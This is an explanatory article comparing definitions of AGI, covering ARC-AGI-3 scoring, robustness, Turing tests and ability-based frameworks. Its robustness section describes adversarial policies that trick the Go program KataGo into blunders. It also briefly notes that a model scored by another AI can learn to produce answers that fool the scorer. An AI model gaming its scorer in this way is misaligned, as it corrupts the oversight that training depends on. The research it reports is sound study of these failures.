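The designers also checked whether each new game was different enough from the others. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. To prevent wins by luck, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

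There are 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and ARC Prize reversed the balance to make preparation harder. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so a system that has mastered the public games must still learn how to play most of the hidden ones.

ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-3 games on members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Participants had one attempt at each game and earned a $5 bonus for each one they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level, so ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. It says the same of ARC-AGI-2.

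Individual results were much more mixed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game, which add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The public games are meant to be the easier ones, so a typical person would probably finish fewer than half of the games in the test.

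### Scoring by squared efficiency

A system's score depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it needs. For each completed level, the score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *h* is the human baseline, measured in actions, and *a* is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A level that the system does not complete scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them.

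Without the square, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. ARC Prize thought this was too generous to systems that get through a level by trial and error. In practice, to save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The system in the example would be cut off after 50 actions and get nothing instead of 1%. A system can lose at most 4% of the credit for a level through this rule.

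The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If the number of these players is even, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the higher of the two middle counts. Because the baseline excludes people who got stuck, a system is compared with the typical successful player, who is better than the typical player on hard levels.

Later levels count more, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. A system that plays the first four levels exactly as efficiently as people but fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 66.7%. If it used twice as many actions on those four levels, it would score 16.7%. The overall score is the average across all games.

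A system that beats the human baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can offset a slightly low score on another. (The formula in the technical report applies the limit before squaring and would allow 132%, but the report's text and the scoring documentation both give the limit as 115%.) A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on the early levels cannot compensate for failing the last one.

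These rules date from April 2026. At the launch in March, the baseline was the second-best human player's performance and the limit was 100%. ARC Prize found that a baseline set by one unusually quick run made luck too important, since in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution. It also found that players who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

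That adjustment is small, but it was as large as the leading models' entire scores at the time. In March, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The April version of the technical report lists Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. Differences between scores this low are very weak evidence of which model was better.

### From below 1% to 30%

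Simple methods initially did better than large language models. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a competition on a preview of the test, with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves on those that did nothing. The runner-up kept a map of every position it had seen. ARC Prize described both as informed searches that relied on chance to find a winning sequence. Their scores are not comparable with those on the full test, which has many more games.

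GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the full test in spring 2026, at a cost of about $10,000, or roughly $180 for each semi-private game. It often mistook new games for old ones. In one run, it played a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In July, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, nearly four times the previous record.

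A system could score roughly 30% by completing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people, or by matching people on 30% of the games and making no progress in the rest. Opus 5 was closer to the second case. It completed five games that no model had completed before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, but all models together had still completed only six of the 25 public games.

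ARC Prize found that, unlike StochasticGoose and other systems that rely on search, the best models generally need about as many actions as a person once they have learned how a game works. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to learn to finish the games but to need far more exploration than people.

ARC Prize measured all the scores in this progression, but companies also publish their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against ARC Prize's 7.8%, after running it with settings that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize has a separate community leaderboard for results that developers report themselves. It does not normally check these results, and it warns readers not to treat them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

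### The 2026 competition and ARC-AGI-4

GPT-6 Astra took the record in September with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one that added the combat rules and another that predicted where the guards would walk. It checked those predictions against what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

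Competition entrants' systems must run offline on a single graphics processor and finish within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), so they cannot use Astra or Claude. By the end of June, Tufa Labs had won ARC Prize's first milestone award of the year for ARC-AGI-3 with a small, openly available model that plays by writing and running code.

The final results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reported that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 prize for a perfect score remains unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won in 2024 or 2025. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier.

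Faisal also gave ARC-AGI-3 scores for newer commercial models. In the standard set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

Now that the grid puzzles and the games are almost too easy to test the best models, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of open-ended innovation, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal.

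## General intelligence as resistance to being fooled

Even a perfect ARC-AGI score does not measure how well a system would do against someone who studied it and searched for tasks it gets wrong. On the robustness view, that search is the better test. If an opponent with modest skill can trick a system repeatedly, the system probably does not understand what it is doing, even if its average score is high.

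### Marcus's robust intelligence

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed "robust artificial intelligence" as the field's next goal. Such a system could "apply what it knows to a wide range of problems" systematically and reliably, and transfer what it learns from one context to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. Marcus called this a more modest goal than AGI and a step toward it.

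He contrasted robust intelligence with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look similar. One image classifier usually recognised school buses but not one lying on its side on a snowy road. A question-answering program read a passage and correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who had played in a Super Bowl at 38. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, it answered "Jeff Dean".

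Marcus also described a small neural network trained to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even, so they ended in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly but turned 1111 into 1110. A person who saw the same examples would conclude that the rule was to repeat the input, but the network had learned an unintended rule that the last digit is always 0. The training examples fit both rules, so the person and the network would both get full marks on a test that used only even numbers.

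Many of Marcus's other examples came from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two left and three joined, it answered seventeen. Today's models can easily answer such questions, so these failures are not evidence about them. Anyone applying his standard to a new model has to look for new failures.

Marcus did not propose a score, but one could be made by grouping questions that an ordinary adult would treat as the same, such as ten versions of the frog problem with different animals, numbers and irrelevant details, and giving credit only when a system gets the whole group right. Suppose two systems each answer 95% of all questions correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, so it gets all ten right in only about 60% of groups. The second gets every question wrong on 5% of the topics and every question right on the rest, so it scores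 95%. The second system is more robust in Marcus's sense, because users can find out what it cannot do and rely on it for everything else.

The result would depend on who wrote the ten versions and how hard they tried to fool the system. Researchers have used a computer to look for ways to fool systems that play Go.

### The argument from exploitability

In February 2023, news spread that Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, had beaten KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He played without computer help, but had studied a strategy that another program had discovered. This was an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to defeat one particular opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported that its adversarial policies won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by tricking it into serious blunders rather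 than by playing Go well.

The result prompted an argument about general intelligence, which can be set out in five premises:

1. A person who is not a top player can learn a strategy that beats the program consistently. The strategy is poor Go, and an amateur can defend against it.
2. The program keeps losing to it. Its developers can train it on many games against the strategy, but attackers then find another one that works.
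3. Nobody knows of a trick like this that works on strong human players. If there were one, a professional would probably not fall for it twice.
4. The best explanation for this difference is that people can notice that they have misunderstood something, work out what went wrong and correct it after one or two losses, while the program cannot.
5. General intelligence requires this ability.

If all five are true, the program lacks something that general intelligence requires, and other systems trained in similar ways may lack it too. People who made the argument were surprised that a person could learn to exploit the program's weakness so easily, but not that it had one, since researchers had already found adversarial inputs for many neural networks. They claimed to have only inconclusive evidence that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is worse than human intelligence in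 some important way.

The second premise partly reflects how KataGo works. Its network does not change while it plays, and it starts each game with no memory of the last, so it will repeat any mistake, whatever the cause. A professional who could not remember the first game might also lose twice. KataGo's continued vulnerability after retraining is harder to explain this way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new versions of the attack defeated programs that had trained against earlier ones, although a human player would find all the versions about equally easy to stop.

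The claim about human players rests on a much less thorough search for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues could train their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they were willing to pay for the computation. An equivalent search against a professional would require playing an enormous number of games and erasing the professional's memory after each one, and it might well reveal a blind spot the professional had never noticed. The evidence on whether people have comparable weaknesses comes from outside Go and is mixed.

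A different objection is that ordinary chess programs beat almost everybody, and most people could never learn to beat them, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. But a chess program wins by playing better chess. The attack on KataGo suggests a misunderstanding, and not merely a lack of strength, because it works even though the attacker plays worse than many amateurs.

The argument is weakest where it moves from KataGo to other AI systems. Nobody thought that KataGo was AGI, and a language model, unlike KataGo, can be told in words what it did wrong and try again. The fourth premise therefore needs to be tested for language models. A tester could point out an error and see whether the model then avoids it in related cases. A system that corrected its misunderstandings after very few losses and explanations would do well under both the robustness view and Chollet's definition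 of intelligence as learning efficiency, because Chollet would count those losses and explanations as experience.

### Three ways to measure it

Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions of robustness for Go programs. They thought the core ideas also applied to more general agents but tested them only on Go. The versions for general systems given here extend their definitions and are not in their paper.

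Under their first definition, a system is "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and reliably do much better. An imaginary all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person does not have to predict the system's mistakes. But the person gets no hindsight and must make the better choice for a good reason. For example, Go beginners sometimes rush to capture stones that their opponent could not have saved anyway. This can block an attack by chance, but it doesn't count as doing better, because the beginners would stop doing it as they improved.

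KataGo is not human-robust, since amateurs can defend against the attacks virtually every time. Its developer, David Wu, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*

For a general system, the test would have to cover everything the system is supposed to do. If one of its jobs were to keep a company's accounts, assessors would search its work for mistakes that an ordinary accountant with the same information would have avoided. A single serious mistake of this kind would be enough to fail the system. This standard is severe because it compares the system's worst performance with people's usual performance. A human accountant who made one careless mistake a year would fail too. Tseng and colleagues describe a system that meets the standard as consistently superhuman, which is more than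 most definitions of AGI require.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation with which an attacker could train a successful opponent. In symbols, their definition is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\{\, C(t) \;:\; \Pr(\pi_t \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\right\}$$

Here π is the system under attack, and the attack succeeds if π wins at most a share *p* of the games. The set 𝒯 contains the training methods available to the attacker, *C*(*t*) is the computation that method *t* uses, and πₜ is the opponent that *t* produces. This opponent may not use more computation per move than π does.

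For example, the original attack won 97% of games after using about 10% as much computation as KataGo's training. At *p* = 3%, KataGo's robustness is therefore at most about a tenth of the computation used to train it. It could be much lower, because there may be an undiscovered attack that needs less computation. At *p* = 50%, no Go program's robustness can exceed the computation used to train it, because an attacker could use the same amount to train an equally good program, which would win half the games.

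A general system has no single opponent and no agreed definition of losing, so testers would have to specify a failure, such as paying a false invoice. They could then estimate how much money it takes to cause that failure, including the cost of the attackers' time, and compare this with the cost of deceiving a human clerk. Even if the costs were equal, the system could still pose a greater risk, because an attack that costs $1 million to develop might work on all 10,000 copies of it, at $100 per copy, while a con artist has to start again with each clerk.

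The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is the rate at which a system's results against an attacker improve with more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly the system improves against a copy of itself whose computation stays fixed. If it improves much more slowly against the attacker, the extra computation is not correcting the underlying mistake. The original attack on KataGo won 97% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps per move, and still won 72% when it used 10 million.

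A tester could give a general system a minute to solve a problem designed to trick it, then an hour and a chance to check its work. A system that had misread a false invoice might notice its mistake on a second reading. But if it had the wrong idea of what makes an invoice valid, it would probably make the same mistake every time it checked.

None of the three definitions measures the ability to learn from a loss, which is central to the exploitability argument. KataGo's extra computation ends with the game, and the definition of training-compute robustness treats the victim as fixed. A more direct measure would count how many times a system loses before the attack and its close variants stop working. This requires a system that can change between attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of defence as future work, in which a program updates while its opponents are still learning to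 exploit it.

### Tests with a hostile examiner

An examiner who talks to a system can also search for its weaknesses. In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how much the judges should know, but later versions of the test do.

One version of the Turing test settles a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that a computer would pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicted that none would. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. The forecasting website Metaculus uses another version. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes a two-hour adversarial Turing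 test among its conditions, and a separate question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets out rules for a test of this kind.

| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Metaculus's separate question |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours per conversation | At least two consecutive hours |
| Judges | Three people, whom a committee chooses | Experts on current AI and how it fails |
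| Human participants | Three people whom the judges do not know | People with the same expertise, who try to show that they are human |
| Medium | Text messages | Any that allows natural language |
| To pass | At least two judges take the computer for a human, and its median rank for humanness is at least as high as that of two of the three people | At least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the people |

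The ranking makes the bet's test much harder. If two judges took the computer for a human but ranked it last of the four, its median rank would be lower than everyone else's and it would fail. Metaculus requires more expert judges but has a more lenient pass mark. With five human participants, the AI needs half the judges to rate it as more human than just one of them.

Unlike a written exam, these tests let judges follow up an answer that seems odd. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions in another Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, because it is the only adversarial one. The judges' questioning is quite short, though. In each trial of the Kapor–Kurzweil test, the computer answers questions for six hours in total, which is 360 questions at one a minute.

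Repeated attempts also favour the computer in the bet. Kurzweil can call for extra test sessions before the final one in 2029, and each session has at least three trials. The published rules do not specify how many trials the computer must pass. If one is enough, a computer with a 10% chance in each trial would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three. Metaculus's separate question is also about the first recorded pass. A test of robustness would have to measure how often the same system passes, because a system that succeeds once against three judges may still be easy to expose.

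A judge can also expose a computer through signs that aren't failures of intelligence, such as answering a difficult multiplication too quickly or knowing too much about too many subjects. To pass, a machine has to hide these signs as well as avoid mistakes. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast of when AGI will arrive, said judges might still be able to identify AI long after it had transformed the economy. The commenter added that an AI could pass and have little economic effect, perhaps because of regulation or because the AI cost too much to replace workers.

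### How much access the attacker gets

A four-digit PIN protects a bank card because the cash machine allows only a few guesses. A thief has a 0.03% chance of finding the right number with three guesses, but is certain to find it with 10,000. Whether the PIN is secure therefore depends on how many guesses the thief gets.

The same is true of AI systems, except that attackers also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, an attacker can only observe what a system does, while with white-box access it can also read the system's parameters. Tseng and colleagues gave their adversary intermediate "gray-box" access, which let it run KataGo's network on any position but not read the parameters. An attacker with white-box access could copy a Go program and win half the games against it without any training, so the program's training-compute robustness at the 50% level would be zero regardless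 of how well it understood Go.

A fair test of whether a system is as intelligent as a person would give attackers the same access to both. Attackers would have a limited number of attempts, and both the person and the system could remember earlier ones. A safety test should assume the access that real attackers will have. For software that anyone can download, this includes unlimited practice against a copy that doesn't remember earlier attempts. A system could therefore pass the first test and still be unsafe to use.

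The attacker may also be another AI system. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, warns about this when one AI system oversees another. During training, for example, one model may score another's answers. The model being scored gets a huge number of attempts and can learn to produce answers that score well because they fool the scorer.

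If the search has no limit, almost any system will fail. Some systems for small, closed tasks are exceptions, such as the noughts-and-crosses program with its stored replies. But a general system has to deal with problems of unlimited length and difficulty, and some will always exceed its memory or available time. These failures do not count against a system's human-robustness, because an ordinary person would not do better.

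No system could meet even that definition if it had to cover every imaginable environment. Tseng and colleagues describe an opponent that plays far better than the system but resigns as soon as it detects a human taking over. A person would always do better than the system against this opponent, however intelligent the system was. So they define human-robustness for a particular environment, and somebody has to decide which environments to include.

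A system can also be robust without being useful. An image classifier that answers "cat" to every picture never changes its answer, however an attacker alters the picture. A chatbot that refuses every request cannot be tricked into giving dangerous instructions. Neither is human-robust, since a person would do better at the task. The noughts-and-crosses program does meet that standard, and is even perfectly robust, in its own game, but it can do nothing else.

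Robustness could therefore be at most a necessary condition for general intelligence. It is more defensible to require that a system be about as hard to fool as an ordinary person, when attackers have the same access to both, than to require that it have no exploitable weaknesses, because people may not meet that standard either. Those who define AGI by the work it can do might reject even the weaker requirement, since a system with serious weaknesses could still do a great deal of paid work wherever nobody had a reason to exploit them.

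## General intelligence as breadth of human ability or economic usefulness

Several definitions of AGI are based on how many human abilities or jobs a system covers, and do not make efficient learning or resistance to attack the deciding condition. Similarly, an employer whose software keeps the accounts and answers customers well may not care how it learned to do so, or whether a determined attacker could trick it.

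### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Gary Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how people's results on different tests correlate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

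One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and built their ten from the rest, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of a machine's sensors and motors. Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

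| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
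| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. Mathematics, for instance, has five, worth 2% each. GPT-4 earned full marks for arithmetic, half marks for both algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus, for a total of 4% out of 10%.

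GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points higher in total than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage. A typical question in that category is what happened in a film the user showed the system last weekend.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with full marks for everything else could score 90% without being able to remember yesterday's conversation, which they call a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, since the total can hide a failure that would make the system much less useful.

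*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes changing the calculation so that strong abilities cannot fully make up for a weak one. It combines the scores using an adjustable exponent *p*. The standard formula of this kind is the power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *sᵢ* is the share of the available marks the system earned on ability *i*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values give the weakest abilities more influence. At *p* = 0.5, the forgetful system drops from 90% to 81% and GPT-5 from 57% to 49%. As *p* approaches zero, both results fall to zero, because each system scored zero on at least one ability. No value of *p* is neutral, because choosing one means deciding how much a missing ability matters.

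Testers also have to decide what counts as remembering. Developers can give a model a long record of its earlier work at the start of each session, or a tool that searches its old files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" because they use a strength to compensate for a weakness, and argue that long records are too expensive and unwieldy for work that takes weeks. However, people also rely on external records, such as diaries. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists how to treat memory among the choices that the definition leaves open, along with the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines. Two careful testers could therefore give the same system different totals.

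Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra has no official total. The zero for memory storage is a 2025 model's score and may not hold for its successors.

Hendrycks and colleagues class problems like ARC-AGI's as on-the-spot reasoning, so even perfect abstract reasoning adds at most 10% to the total score. GPT-5 lost half the marks for working out rules from examples and scored zero on a card-sorting task where the player must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". These failures take little off a total of 100, but Chollet would consider them almost all that matters in judging general intelligence.

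### DeepMind's levels and profiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a required level of performance.

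*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the levels. A general system is "Competent" if it performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" outperforming everyone. The Go program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso system. Language models of around 2024 were general but only "Emerging", the level below Competent. Forrester's analysts called Astra an early form of Competent AGI.

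*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the grid for having only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". They proposed five degrees instead. With two columns, a system that can do 60 of 100 tasks and one that can do 95 might both count as general, although the second could replace far more human work.

The grid does include learning. In the version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Unlike Chollet, however, Morris and colleagues did not make learning the measure of all the other abilities.

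Their grid rates systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) kept this principle in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, so that the test would not favour any particular way of building AI. Outsiders can also test a system without knowing how it works inside. But a system that has memorised the answers looks the same as one that worked them out. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions and an independent party to check the tests and results.

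They divide cognition into ten faculties, though not the same ten as Hendrycks and colleagues. These include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and ability to control it. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperformed. There is no overall score, so excellent reasoning cannot make up for poor memory.

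Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Most people would fail this test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. The real share would be higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

Their paper profiles three imaginary systems and no real ones. They found that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition lacked good tests, and that many existing tests in other areas were public. They were working with academics to create private tests.

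Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools, because users get both. A model that looks up a fact would get credit for it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the search tool had covered up a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach oddly implies that a person would become more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Most economically valuable work

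OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't list the abilities such systems need. To check whether a system qualifies, someone would have to list the work people are paid for, decide how much each kind counts, and compare the system, working largely unsupervised, with workers on the same jobs.

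"Most" could refer to hours or to wages, and whether a system qualifies can depend on which. If people spent 60% of working hours on jobs that pay $15 an hour and 40% on jobs that pay $50, a system that outperformed them only in the better-paid jobs would cover 40% of the hours but 69% of the wages. The Charter also does not exclude physical work. If nursing and construction count, its standard is much harder for software without a capable robot to meet than the DeepMind grid's.

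The closest thing OpenAI has to a test of its definition is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on work in 44 occupations. Experts from each field compared documents and other finished work by AI models with work by professionals, without knowing which was which. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts".

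A system that won every comparison would not necessarily meet the Charter's standard, because the test is better evidence of the quality of a system's work than of its autonomy. People had already chosen each task and described what to produce, which is often a large part of a job.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for Astra. The omission is odd, given that the company's president spoke of an AGI era at the launch. Live Science reported that Astra ranked below its predecessor on workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which gives some reason to doubt that the missing result would have been impressive.

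OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a leader in professional work and software engineering. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that Astra needed about 47% less time per task. These figures show that Astra is better than an earlier model, but not that it outperforms the people who do such work for a living.

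Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions altogether. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. This is a good objection to a profit threshold but a weaker one to the Charter's definition, since an iPhone does not do most people's jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

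A more serious difficulty is that the range of valuable work changes. When machines take over a job, the price of that work usually falls and people move to other work. Farm machinery and power looms now outperform people at much of what workers were paid for in 1800, yet nobody calls them generally intelligent. A system could therefore keep taking over jobs without ever covering "most" of the work that remains, or it could cover most valuable work one year but not the next. OpenAI would need to specify a date and a list of jobs to make its definition testable.

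According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 give less attention to AGI than the company's 2018 Charter did. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it will update its positions as it learns more. That is reasonable for a company, but it gives outsiders another reason to want a test that OpenAI does not control.

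### The claim that AGI is already here

Four academics argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026, seven months before Astra, that language models had already reached AGI (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). They started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then asked what people normally accept as evidence of it in one another.

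Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues used. The first is ordinary conversation, and GPT-4.5 had already passed for human in 73% of trials in a Turing test, more often than the real people did. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody demands the third of a human.

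Their comparison with individual people is the strongest part of the argument. No person knows every subject, so it would be unfair to require that of a machine. The comparison also explains how they could reach the opposite verdict from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had put GPT-5 at 57% four months earlier. A person with severe amnesia may score zero for storing new memories, but few people would say they no longer have general intelligence. One commenter in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, defended language models this way. But someone who could remember nothing from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs, so the same gap matters a great deal under OpenAI's definition.

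Chen and colleagues anticipated several objections, including that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on problems that are really new. They replied that human intelligence might itself be "a sophisticated version" of the same thing (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). They also dismissed theories that predict AI will fail at tasks just beyond its current abilities, then change the prediction each time it succeeds.

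That is a fair complaint about some critics, but olympiad results do not establish whether models can handle new kinds of problems. Each olympiad problem is new but belongs to a familiar type, with thousands of worked examples available for training. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared a month after the comment, with games meant to be of an unfamiliar kind, the best models scored below 1%. Astra's later success on that test is more relevant to the objection than any olympiad medal.

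Another objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. Chollet could agree that the two masters are equally skilled, but he defines intelligence by how they acquired that skill, so the example does not answer him.

On errors, they pointed out that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics she is unsure about, and that her mistakes will mostly be on those topics. A language model's mistakes are harder to predict. Marcus drew the same distinction between robust and pointillistic intelligence, which concerns where errors occur more than how many there are.

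Marcus also co-wrote a reply in *Nature*. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good test results are weak evidence because developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or similar material. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. People and models often gave the same verdicts, but people became less confident when evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended not to.

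They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. These figures are weaker evidence about intelligence, because firms can be slow to adopt a useful system and the studies date from 2025 or earlier.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a deeper problem at Daily Nous. In principle, a huge table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could not exist, because even with only 26 letters and a space there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks the table still proves his point that the right output is not enough to show intelligence, so how a system produces its answers is also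 evidence.

Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*. He argues that there is no need to suppose a language model is intelligent, because its known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain what it does. But knowing what a model was trained to predict does not explain how it solves a particular problem. And if a complete explanation ruled out intelligence, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully understood the brain. Vannacci would say that people are different because we get the concept of intelligence from them, but then only machines have to meet his standard.

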